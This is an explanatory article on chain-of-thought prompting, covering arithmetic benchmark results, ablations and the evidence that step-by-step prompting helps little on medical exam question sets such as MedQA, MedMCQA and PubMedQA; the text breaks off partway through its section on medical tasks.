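# Chain-of-thought prompting for structured reasoning and its limits on clinical tasks

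## Chain-of-thought prompting and the medical question sets used to test it

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it answers a question. A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue any text it is given, which is called the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) and more than doubled the largest models' scores on one set of arithmetic word problems. On medical questions, the method has produced smaller gains, no gain, or lower scores. Researchers disagree about why, and understanding the disagreement requires knowing what the prompts contain and which questions the models had to answer.

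### How the prompts work

A prompt can contain a question alone, a question with an instruction, or a question preceded by a few solved examples, called exemplars. A prompt with exemplars is few-shot (five-shot if it has five), and a prompt without any is zero-shot. Neither kind changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, consider this a main advantage because the method needs no large training dataset.

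The usual baseline is direct answering, in which the prompt asks for only the answer and the model writes no steps. On multiple-choice questions, the model doesn't need to write anything. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) compared the probabilities the model gave the letters A to D as the next token and counted the most likely letter as its answer.

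Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference between standard and chain-of-thought prompting by asking how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. Both prompts open with the same exemplar question, about how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. In the standard prompt, the exemplar gives only the answer, 11. The model copies that format and incorrectly answers 27 for the apples. The chain-of-thought prompt differs only in that the exemplar includes the working: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes out its own working for the apples, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

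The steps have to come before the answer because a language model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. When the model reaches the words "The answer is", the text it is continuing already contains 3 + 6 = 9. Wei and colleagues chose the term "chain of thought" over "solution" or "explanation" partly because those usually follow the answer.

The method also works without exemplars. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced them with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", and ran the model twice on each question. The first prompt is the question followed by that sentence, and the model responds with its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first and adds this reasoning and a phrase that calls for the answer in a fixed form, such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" for multiple-choice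 questions. A simple rule then takes the first part of the model's completion that fits the format, so for a numerical question "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. Few-shot prompts don't need the second run because their exemplars end in a fixed phrase, which the model imitates. The zero-shot version is the generic form of chain-of-thought prompting because it uses the same sentence for coin flips, algebra and medicine.

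*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a question about a 22-year-old marathon runner with right-sided rib pain on long runs. The examination finds that ribs 4 and 5 on the right do not move properly on breathing out. The model must choose the muscle that would help most to correct this by a direct method: (A) anterior scalene, (B) latissimus dorsi, (C) pectoralis minor or (D) quadratus lumborum. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) provides templates that fit such a question. In the direct template, "among A through D, the answer is" follows the question and options, and the model supplies a letter. In the step-by-step template, "Let's think step by step" comes first, and the model writes its reasoning before the answer phrase appears.

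The correct answer is C. Nori and colleagues print two chains that lead to it, both meant for use in exemplars. An expert wrote the first for Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. It consists of one observation, that pectoralis minor is the only one of the four muscles that originates from the outer surfaces of the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, wrote the second after receiving the question and its correct answer. In that chain, the internal intercostal is the main muscle that pulls the ribs down but is not among the options, so the answer is pectoralis minor, which can also pull them down when the shoulder blade is fixed.

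These steps differ from the ones about apples, where anyone who knows subtraction can check that 23 − 20 = 3 from the line itself. The runner's case doesn't imply where pectoralis minor originates, so the model has to supply that fact. If the fact is wrong, the model can choose the wrong answer even when its reasoning is orderly.

### Ensembling

A language model can produce different text from the same prompt if it samples each next piece of text according to its probability instead of always choosing the most likely one. A setting called the temperature controls how much the samples vary. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many chains of thought for each question and kept the most frequent final answer. They call this self-consistency; a more general name is ensembling. It relies on the hypothesis that correct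 chains tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers.

Liévin and colleagues write the estimated probability of an answer as

$$p(x \mid y) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left[x \in z_i\right]$$

where $y$ is the prompt, $x$ is a candidate answer, and $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are the $k$ sampled completions, each with its own chain and final answer. The term in the sum is 1 if completion $z_i$ gives the answer $x$ and 0 if it does not. The right-hand side is therefore the share of the $k$ completions that give $x$, and the ensemble's answer is the $x$ with the largest share. The chains themselves have no vote.

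Suppose a researcher samples five completions for the runner's question and they end in C, C, B, C and D. Here $k = 5$, and the estimates are 3/5 = 0.6 for C, 0.2 each for B and D, and 0 for A, so the ensemble answers C. If one of the C completions had ended in B instead, B and C would have tied at 0.4, so five samples give a rough estimate. The standard error of a share of 0.6 is about 0.22 with five samples and about 0.05 with 100, the largest number that Liévin and colleagues drew.

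Voting removes errors that differ from one sample to the next, but not those that most samples share, such as a mistake about where a muscle originates. The procedure also needs a fixed set of possible answers, as Wang and colleagues note, or a measure of whether two free texts agree. Multiple-choice questions have a fixed set of answers, unlike discharge summaries.

### Four medical question sets

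Research on medical prompting repeatedly uses the same four question sets. The table gives their size and format. The MMLU total comes from *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system.

| Set | Source of the questions | Answer format | Questions for testing | Average length | Human reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | Licensing exams and mock tests | One of four options | 1,273 of 12,723 | 117 words | About 60% to pass |
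| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests | One of four options | 6,150 of 193,155, plus 4,183 for development | 13 words | About 90% for top candidates |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research articles | Yes, no or maybe | 500 of 1,000 with expert labels | 253 words, with the abstract | 78% for a single person |
| MMLU, medical subjects | Practice questions and course material | One of four options | 1,089 | About 105 words in the licensing-exam part | About 87% at the 95th percentile, licensing-exam part only |

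Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, compiled MedQA from exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Prompting studies mostly use the American questions, which follow the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Some ask for a single fact, while others describe a patient in a long paragraph and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next examination. In one example, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. The description includes unprotected sex on a recent trip, white cells in the urine and a negative urine culture, along with his well-controlled diabetes and his mother's rheumatoid arthritis. The answer is infection with *Chlamydia trachomatis*.

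USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts* puts the usual pass mark at about 60 percent of items correct, though this varies between the three Steps and between forms of the same Step. Researchers often use that figure as a benchmark for models, but it fits MedQA only loosely because the set pools all three Steps and mixes real questions with mock ones. Jin and colleagues also deleted one wrong option from each question for copyright reasons, which raises the expected score for random guessing to 25 percent.

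MedMCQA is much larger and its questions are much shorter. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) built it around two Indian exams, AIIMS PG and NEET-PG, which doctors with a first medical degree take to enter specialist training. Mock questions form the training set, AIIMS PG questions the test set and NEET-PG questions the development set. Many studies, including that of Nori and colleagues, report scores on the development set, so MedMCQA scores from different studies do not always cover the same questions. The dataset covers 21 subjects. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, includes it and lists question types that range from retrieving a fact to comparing options and choosing a treatment. Liévin and colleagues judge MedMCQA to be more focused on knowledge than the USMLE questions, which focus more on problem-solving.

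Liévin and colleagues give 50% as the pass mark for MedMCQA, but NEET-PG has no fixed pass mark. Its cut-off is a percentile, which ranks candidates against each other. For general-category candidates in 2025 it was the 50th percentile, or 276 of 800 marks. In January 2026 the examining board lowered it to the 7th percentile, or 103 marks (NBEMS, 2026). The Hitavada's *NEET-PG 2025 Cut-off lowered to 0 percentile* (2026) reported that more than 18,000 training places were still vacant at the time. A cut-off that changes with the number of vacant places does not measure competence, and a model that "passes" MedMCQA has only answered more than half of the questions correctly.

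*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is a reading test built from research articles whose titles are questions. The system reads each article's abstract with the conclusion removed and decides whether the text supports yes, no or maybe. One question is whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, afterwards. The abstract reports a rate of 16% with statins and 33% without, so the answer is yes. Nearly all the questions in a sample that Jin and colleagues analysed required reasoning about quantities. The test has no pass mark, but yes is the right answer to 55% of the expert-labelled questions, so a system that always says yes would score about that much. Some researchers, as in *SEMA-RAG*, withhold the abstract so that the system has to find the evidence itself. This is a different and harder task, so its scores are not comparable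 with the ordinary ones.

MMLU is a general test of 57 subjects that Hendrycks and colleagues assembled from freely available questions. Nori and colleagues count six subjects as medical: clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, professional medicine, college biology and college medicine. The pass mark of about 60% is meaningful only for professional medicine, the one subject made up of USMLE practice questions. Even professional medicine is not interchangeable with MedQA, since Codex, an OpenAI model that Liévin and colleagues tested on both, scored about 13 points lower on MedQA.

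The size of a question set limits how small a difference between two prompts it can reliably detect. Liévin and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of an accuracy score as $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/N}$, where $\theta$ is the true accuracy and $N$ the number of questions. At $\theta = 0.5$, this is 5 percentage points for 100 questions, 2.2 for PubMedQA's 500 questions and 1.4 for MedQA's 1,273. A one-point gain on PubMedQA could therefore be due to chance.

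### Exam questions, clinical notes and patients

In an exam case, someone has already collected the findings, selected which to report and written them up clearly. For example, a case about a man with painful urination may include his sexual history and urine culture results. In a consultation, he may not mention a relevant trip unless the clinician asks, and the clinician has to decide whether to treat him before the culture results are back. The clinician also has no list of four options with exactly one right answer, and waiting may be the right decision. The USMLE tests some of these skills with case simulations in Step 3, but the multiple-choice question sets omit those simulations.

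Clinical notes also differ from the question sets because staff write them for other staff, in abbreviations, over days or years, with gaps, repetitions and contradictory entries. The notes come without a question, and typical tasks are to find a diagnosis in the record or summarise an admission. Jin and colleagues contrast MedQA with emrQA, a dataset built on electronic medical records, where the task is to find the line of the record that answers a query. PubMedQA supplies a document, but it is an edited abstract about a group of patients, and in about three quarters of the sampled cases it already includes a written interpretation of its numbers. Pal and colleagues also removed every question that depended on a picture or a table.

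Chain-of-thought prompting helps less on medical questions than on arithmetic, and explanations differ. One is that the generic prompt does not suit clinical work, and Liévin and colleagues did find that direct answering often matched or beat it. Nori and colleagues instead hold that a general model already has the medical ability and that a better-composed prompt brings it out, a position others extend to prompts found by algorithmic search. The opposing view, which Nori and colleagues call the prevalent assumption, is that the model itself needs medical knowledge or training, for instance through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes its parameters.

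## What step-by-step prompting achieves on structured reasoning

The evidence for chain-of-thought prompting is strongest in arithmetic. In 2022, Wei and colleagues compared it with direct answering on five families of models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. The models ranged from 350 million to 540 billion parameters. The researchers wrote eight worked examples by hand and used them untuned for four of their five sets of math word problems. For the fifth set, which is multiple-choice algebra, they took four examples from its training questions.

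Direct answering did worst on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school problems that take several steps to solve. The table gives the percentage of these problems that some of the models solved.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |
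| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The best earlier result was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that researchers had fine-tuned and paired with a second model to check its answers. PaLM and Codex exceeded that with eight exemplars and no further training.

The small models wrote fluent but illogical chains, and most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored lower with steps than without. That threshold applies to the models of 2022. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) report in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* that Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, solved 18.5% of GSM8K problems when answering directly and 85.4% with steps.

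Step-by-step prompting helped more on problems that need more steps. MAWPS, one of the sets Wei and colleagues used, has subsets of different difficulty. The easiest subset has problems such as finding how many bottle caps are in a box that held 7 after someone adds 7 more. The largest PaLM model solved 94.1% of these problems with or without step-by-step prompting. On the hardest subset, where a problem takes several operations, the prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Part of this pattern is a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves 94% of a set has little left to gain.

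Chain-of-thought prompting also worked on problems longer than those in the exemplars. One task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". With exemplars of two-word names, the method raised PaLM's accuracy on other two-word names from 7.6% to almost 100%. With the same exemplars, PaLM solved 63% of four-word names, on which direct answering failed.

### What the ablations rule out

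With a chain of thought, the model sees examples of reasoning, writes an equation, and produces more text. Wei and colleagues tested these effects separately in ablations, experiments that keep one part of a method and drop the rest. The scores below are for LaMDA on GSM8K, where direct answering reached 6.5% and the full method reached 14.3%.

In one ablation, the model wrote only an equation before its answer and scored 5.4%, so the equation by itself does not explain the gain. Putting the problem into words first seems to help the model find the right equation. In one problem, Mike plays table tennis for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first 20 and 25% more in the second 20. Going straight to an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. With a chain, it worked out the second half as 4 × 1.25 = 5 and correctly answered 9. On ASDiv, a set of simpler problems, the equation alone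 did almost as well as the full chain (45.9% against 46.6%).

Another ablation tested whether more computation alone improves accuracy. A language model does roughly the same amount of work for each token, so a longer output gives it more computation before it answers. The researchers had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation before answering, and it scored 6.4%, no better than direct answering.

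In the remaining ablation, Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer to test whether reasoning in a prompt simply helps a model access knowledge from its training. If so, the position of the reasoning should not matter much. The model scored 6.1%, so the steps do have to come before the answer.

This last result is weaker evidence about knowledge than it first seems. Because the model had to answer before reasoning, it could not write down a useful fact and then use it, nor could it work through the arithmetic first. The result shows that reasoning in the exemplars is not enough, but not whether writing out facts about the question at hand helps a model recall the right one, which the question about the runner's ribs would require.

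### Robustness and errors

Chain-of-thought prompting improved arithmetic regardless of who wrote the exemplars. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K with standard prompting. When three of the researchers each wrote chains for the same eight problems, it scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%. It scored 11.1% with chains in a deliberately terse style and about 12.6% with exemplars that crowd workers had written for GSM8K's training set.

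The wording of the exemplars mattered more outside arithmetic. When models had to track whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it, accuracy was 99.6% with one researcher's exemplars and 71.4% with another's. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that worked for reversing a five-item list, but a third wrote one that let the model do it perfectly. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites later studies in which exemplars with invalid reasoning still led models to correct answers, as long as the prompt kept a coherent structure. Exemplars seem to work largely by showing the model what form its answer should take.

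Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers to GSM8K and sorted them by what it would take to repair the chain:

- 4 chains needed only a correct calculation. In one, the model wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300.
- 8 had a wrong number in an otherwise sound argument, such as an hourly wage of 30 dollars in place of 50 weeks.
- 11 lacked a single step. Asked how many instructions two recipes have in total, the model found 20 and 40 and answered 40.
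- 27 needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the problem.

Most of LaMDA's failures came from setting up the problem wrongly. Consistent with this, giving the models a calculator for the equations in their chains of thought raised GSM8K scores by only 1.7 to 3.5 points.

The researchers also read 50 correct answers and found sound reasoning behind almost all of them. They attribute this to the numerical answer format, because a model rarely reaches the right number by accident. They found that a model was much more likely to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Nearly all the medical question sets use these formats.

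### The same gain from one sentence

Kojima and colleagues obtained most of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting without giving any examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, the hardest MAWPS subset, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight examples with answers but no steps gave 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K. Eight examples with steps did best, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

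The prompt has to ask for reasoning. Of 16 phrases the researchers tried on MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" scored highest. "Let's think" gave 57.5% accuracy, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. Solved examples can be worse than "Let's think step by step" if they come from the wrong kind of task. With examples from a multiple-choice set of everyday questions, the model solved 27.0% of MultiArith problems.

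Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life, from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some of the wrong answers followed reasonable reasoning. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house". The answer key lists "child's room". When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model wrote a sensible paragraph about exercise, diet and sleep, then chose three of the five options instead of one.

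On StrategyQA, another set, which has yes-or-no questions that require a model to combine several facts, the gain from step-by-step prompting depended almost entirely on the phrase researchers used to collect the direct answer. With one phrase, direct answering scored 12.7% and step-by-step prompting 54.8%, an apparent gain of 42 points. With "The answer is", direct answering scored 54.3% and step-by-step prompting 52.3%, which is 2 points lower.

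### Where the gains stop

By 2024, researchers were using chain-of-thought prompting on almost every kind of task, and Sprague and colleagues checked whether the results justified this. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared the method with direct answering on the same model and data, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper had tried several prompts, Sprague and colleagues used the best-performing one for each method.

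Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1 without it. Sprague and colleagues do not count this 0.7-point difference in the method's favour, because writing out steps takes more computation and a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount, for instance through ensembling.

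Published results can mislead if researchers mostly report tasks where a method works, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. They used zero-shot prompts, and adding exemplars barely changed which datasets benefited from chain-of-thought. The averages over the 14 models were as follows.

| Kind of task | Example | Direct answering (%) | Chain-of-thought prompting (%) | Gain (points) |
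|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | logic puzzles | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | murder mysteries | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

For the last three rows, Sprague and colleagues tested whether the gain was statistically significant for each pairing of model and dataset. It was significant in 59 pairings, about a third, and 26 of those were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

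MMLU is relevant here because it includes the medical subjects used in many prompting studies. To find the source of the gain from step-by-step prompting, the researchers split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. They report that questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the gain, but the share varied widely across the 14 models. It was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 57.6% for GPT-4o and 9.8% for Llama 2 7B, with a median of about 62%.

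Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU by 4.2 points. Questions with an equals sign made up a tenth of the set and supplied 2.4 of those points, so accuracy on them rose by roughly 23 points. Accuracy on the other questions rose by about 2 points, so the steps helped GPT-4o a little even without equations. On MMLU Pro, which has far more mathematical questions, those with an equals sign accounted for 96.7% of GPT-4o's gain.

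The equals sign is a marker that researchers can apply only afterwards, since it often appears first in the model's own response. For a definition that applies in advance, Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if there is a natural and widely agreed formal system for it, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. Formally, some function $f$ turns the question $q$ into a symbolic expression $S$, and a solver then computes the answer $\hat{a}$:

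$$S = f(q), \qquad \hat{a} = \text{solve}(S)$$

"What is 12 × 4?" meets the definition, and so does a word problem that a reader can turn into an equation. The paper's example of a question that does not meet it is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Someone could write a physical simulation of rivers and cups, but there is no agreed way to do it, and a person answers by thinking of a waterfall.

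Many questions require both a rule and ordinary judgement. In the murder mysteries in the table, the murderer is whoever has a motive, the means and an opportunity, but deciding whether a remark in the story amounts to a motive takes judgement.

### Planning and execution

The definition divides a problem into two stages: planning, which turns the question into a formal statement, and execution, which computes the answer from it. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney said there were 48 people, which overstated the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and execution gives 40.

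Sprague and colleagues measured how much the written steps contribute to each stage. They compared direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting with three other methods in which the model first wrote a plan as a short computer program or a set of logical formulas. The model then answered straight from the plan, worked through the plan in steps, or handed it to a solver, which was a Python interpreter for mathematics and an automated theorem prover for logic. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B.

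| Dataset | Direct answer | Plan, direct answer | Chain of thought | Plan, chain of thought | Plan, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.1 | 42.2 | 96.1 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K-Hard (larger numbers) | 12.8 | 15.8 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 68.0 |
| ContextHub (deductive logic) | 50.0 | 53.5 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 91.7 |
| FOLIO (first-order logic) | 69.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 73.9 | 70.0 |

On GSM8K, writing a plan raised accuracy by only 3 points over direct answering, while working through the plan in steps raised it by more than 50. The model could set up the problem but needed to write down intermediate results to carry out the operations. Sprague and colleagues conclude that the steps help mainly with execution, and they call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver.

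GSM8K-Hard shows why a solver does better. It has the same problems as GSM8K but with larger numbers, so the plans are no harder to write. A language model has to predict the digits of each product as text and makes more mistakes as the numbers get longer, while the interpreter calculates exactly at any size.

However, a solver works only if it can parse the plan it is given. On FOLIO, errors in the formulas stopped the theorem prover in 16.7% of cases for Llama and 46.8% for Mistral 7B, a smaller model. The researchers used random guesses in these cases, and chain of thought beat the solver on FOLIO for all four models they tested. On the original GSM8K, the solver did better only for Mistral 7B, because the other models already handled the small numbers well.

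The claim that written steps mainly improve execution seems to contradict Wei and colleagues, who attributed most of LaMDA's errors to misunderstanding the problem. The difference probably comes from the models. In 2022, LaMDA often could not produce a correct plan, and a calculator cannot fix a wrong equation. The models of 2024 planned grade-school problems well, so steps could improve only their execution. The table-tennis example also suggests that written steps help a weaker model plan, so the claim applies to fairly capable models working on problems they understand.

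### Models that write steps unasked

These experiments rely on models answering directly unless the prompt asks for steps. Newer models often write out steps without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes this to training data that is now full of step-by-step solutions. An explicit prompt may then interfere. Reasoning models go further because developers use reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering.

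Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025) that asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the average accuracy of non-reasoning models but made their answers more variable, so they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Reasoning models gained little or nothing from the prompt and took longer to answer.

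If a model reasons without being asked to, a comparison of step-by-step and direct prompting may be comparing reasoning with reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct condition. When they told 29 models with public parameters to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time.

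The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The most accurate of the 36 models studied gained 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points over the answers it was forced to give immediately. Changing the baseline also reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. Flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so any figure for their gain depends on how researchers construct the direct answer.

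This could undermine the finding that steps do little outside mathematics, since a baseline that already includes some reasoning makes every gain look smaller. Sprague and colleagues could partly check for this in their own experiments because they recorded where in each response the answer began. Under direct answering, it began on average within about the first 60 characters, while chains usually ran to several hundred characters or more. The same check isn't possible for their survey of 1,218 published comparisons, which took its figures from other researchers' tables.

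Writing out steps still helps models with mathematics, even where they no longer need to be told to do it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small open models on 25 tasks. Steps raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% for one and from 52% to 77% for the other. The researchers then prompted the models for direct answers and changed their hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text so far inside a model. They rotated the hidden state at the end of each prompt once towards a direction associated with correct answers. The models reached 85% and 86% while writing a tenth as much text. This method cannot replace chain-of-thought prompting in practice, because the researchers built a separate direction for each question and had to know which states led to the correct answer. But the result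 suggests that a model can contain what it needs to solve a problem that it gets wrong when it answers directly.

Recent comparisons of models with reasoning switched on and off mostly show the older pattern, with some exceptions. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark in which longer reasoning improved results on arithmetic, formal logic, algorithms and strategic games. On simple factual questions, it often made no difference or made the answers worse, and the benchmark includes 72 domains where it helped little or not at all.

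Step-by-step reasoning does not always improve results on structured tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests models on character-level tasks that have an exact procedure, such as recognising a palindrome. Reasoning made no difference on four tasks that Gemma4-31B already did almost perfectly. This matches Wei and colleagues' results on one-step problems, where there was also little room to improve. Qwen3.6-27B did worse on palindromes with reasoning than without.

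Reasoning can also help on tasks that lack formal structure. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models on judging the feelings expressed in a text. Reasoning helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on a dataset that asks for fine-grained emotions. On film reviews, reasoning models scored 4.8 points lower on average than their counterparts, though the results varied widely. On Amazon reviews, they scored 3.6 points lower. There is no agreed formal system for recognising emotions, so the difficulty of the task seems to matter as well as its form.

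The most important exception for medicine concerns factual knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and FRAMES, which has questions that require combining several facts. Turning reasoning on improved GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on SimpleQA and 50.3% on FRAMES, and most of the other models also improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more false answers with reasoning on, partly because it had declined to answer more than 58% of the questions with reasoning off. These results show that reasoning can help a model recall facts, but the models were trained to reason, so prompting an ordinary model may not produce the same gains.

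### What this predicts for medical questions

If Sprague and colleagues are right, chain-of-thought prompting should help on medical questions to the extent that they involve calculation. For example, if a child weighs 18 kg, the dose is 15 mg per kg, and the medicine contains 30 mg per ml, the child needs 18 × 15 = 270 mg, which is 270 ÷ 30 = 9 ml. The plan is simple, and writing out the two operations should make a model more reliable. A calculator should do better still, particularly with awkward numbers, as long as the model chooses the right formula and copies the right values from the record.

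Step-by-step prompting should help little on recall questions, such as the one about the runner's ribs, because steps cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The GPT-5 results don't rule out that steps help a model retrieve a fact it has learned, but any such gain would depend more on the model and its training than on the prompt. MedMCQA relies on recall the most of the four datasets, so it should show the smallest gains.

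PubMedQA questions involve quantities, but many require only a comparison, as the one about statins does. These resemble the one-step arithmetic problems on which large models gained nothing from step-by-step prompting.

The effect of step-by-step prompting is hardest to predict on MedQA's long patient descriptions. Diagnosis can resemble solving the murder mysteries, since both combine a rule about which findings must be present with considerable judgement about whether they are. On those mysteries, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 64.0% to 77.6% with step-by-step prompting. On MuSiQue, which also requires models to link several facts, the 14 models showed no overall improvement. Prompting a model to work through the findings in order might therefore add a few points on MedQA or none, depending on whether its errors come from losing track of the findings or from not knowing what they mean.

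## The case that a generic step-by-step prompt falls short on medical tasks

The main evidence that a generic step-by-step instruction does not suit clinical work comes from studies of exam questions, clinical notes and a model that Google trained on medical text. These studies vary in strength. In one, part of the performance loss probably comes from how the researchers cut off and scored the model's output. Written steps clearly help with medical calculations, however.

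### Exam questions

Liévin and colleagues started in July 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They tried 30 step-by-step instructions, or cues, and chose five for the main comparison. One was "Let's think step by step". The others had medical wording, such as "Let's think step by step like a medical expert" and "Let's derive the differential diagnosis" (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms).

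| Question set | Direct answering (%) | Mean of the five cues (%) | Standard deviation across cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 46.0 | 46.1 | 0.7 |
| MedMCQA (development set) | 44.0 | 40.4 | 2.2 |
| PubMedQA | 73.2 | 59.9 | 3.5 |

On MedQA, "Let's think step by step" beat direct answering by 1.1 points, which is less than the standard error for a set of that size. None of the medical versions of the prompt did significantly better than this plain one. Scores fell on MedMCQA, as might be expected for a set that depends mostly on recall. The loss on PubMedQA is harder to explain. Reasoning in steps can add little to the comparisons its questions require, but the score fell by 13 points, to only about 5 points above what always answering yes would score.

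These results are evidence against the generic instruction and against the simplest way to adapt it to medicine, adding a phrase about experts. None of them comes from a prompt that tells the model how to work through a case.

Christoffer Hother, a clinical immunologist and co-author, read 50 of the chains that InstructGPT wrote for MedQA questions. He noted whether each chain contained at least one good example, and at least one bad example, of reasoning, recall and reading, so the same chain could be counted as having both.

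| Found at least once in the chain | 16 chains with a correct answer | 34 chains with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning step | 94% | 59% |
| Correct recall of knowledge | 87% | 65% |
| Incorrect reasoning step | 12% | 86% |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 25% | 74% |
| Misreading of the question or context | 6% | 50% |

Three quarters of the wrong chains had a gap or an error in medical knowledge, which supports the view that the model needs more medical knowledge. But 47% of the wrong chains were inconclusive, meaning the model had not narrowed the options to one. The second prompt made it pick a letter anyway.

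A false statement in a chain of thought also doesn't prove that the model lacks the correct fact. One question describes a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia and asks which factor most strongly indicates a poor prognosis. The answer is the chromosome abnormality in his cancer cells (his cytogenetics). With a cue that asked for "inductive reasoning", InstructGPT wrote that children with leukaemia generally do better than adults and that this abnormality has a poor prognosis, and answered correctly. With the "medical expert" cue, the same model wrote that children under ten are much more likely to relapse and chose his age.

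In December 2022 the researchers moved to Codex and gave it five exemplars with written explanations. Without exemplars, Codex wrote poor chains. They sampled 100 chains per question and took the most frequent answer, which reached 60.2% on MedQA, 59.7% on the MedMCQA development set and 78.2% on PubMedQA. Accuracy rose with the number of samples, so voting explains some of the improvement, but the model and the exemplars had also changed, and the scores do not show how much each contributed. Voting alone was less reliable. A majority vote over InstructGPT's answers to the direct prompt and the five cues scored 50.0% on MedQA, but 42.4% on MedMCQA and 70.4% on PubMedQA, both lower than direct answering.

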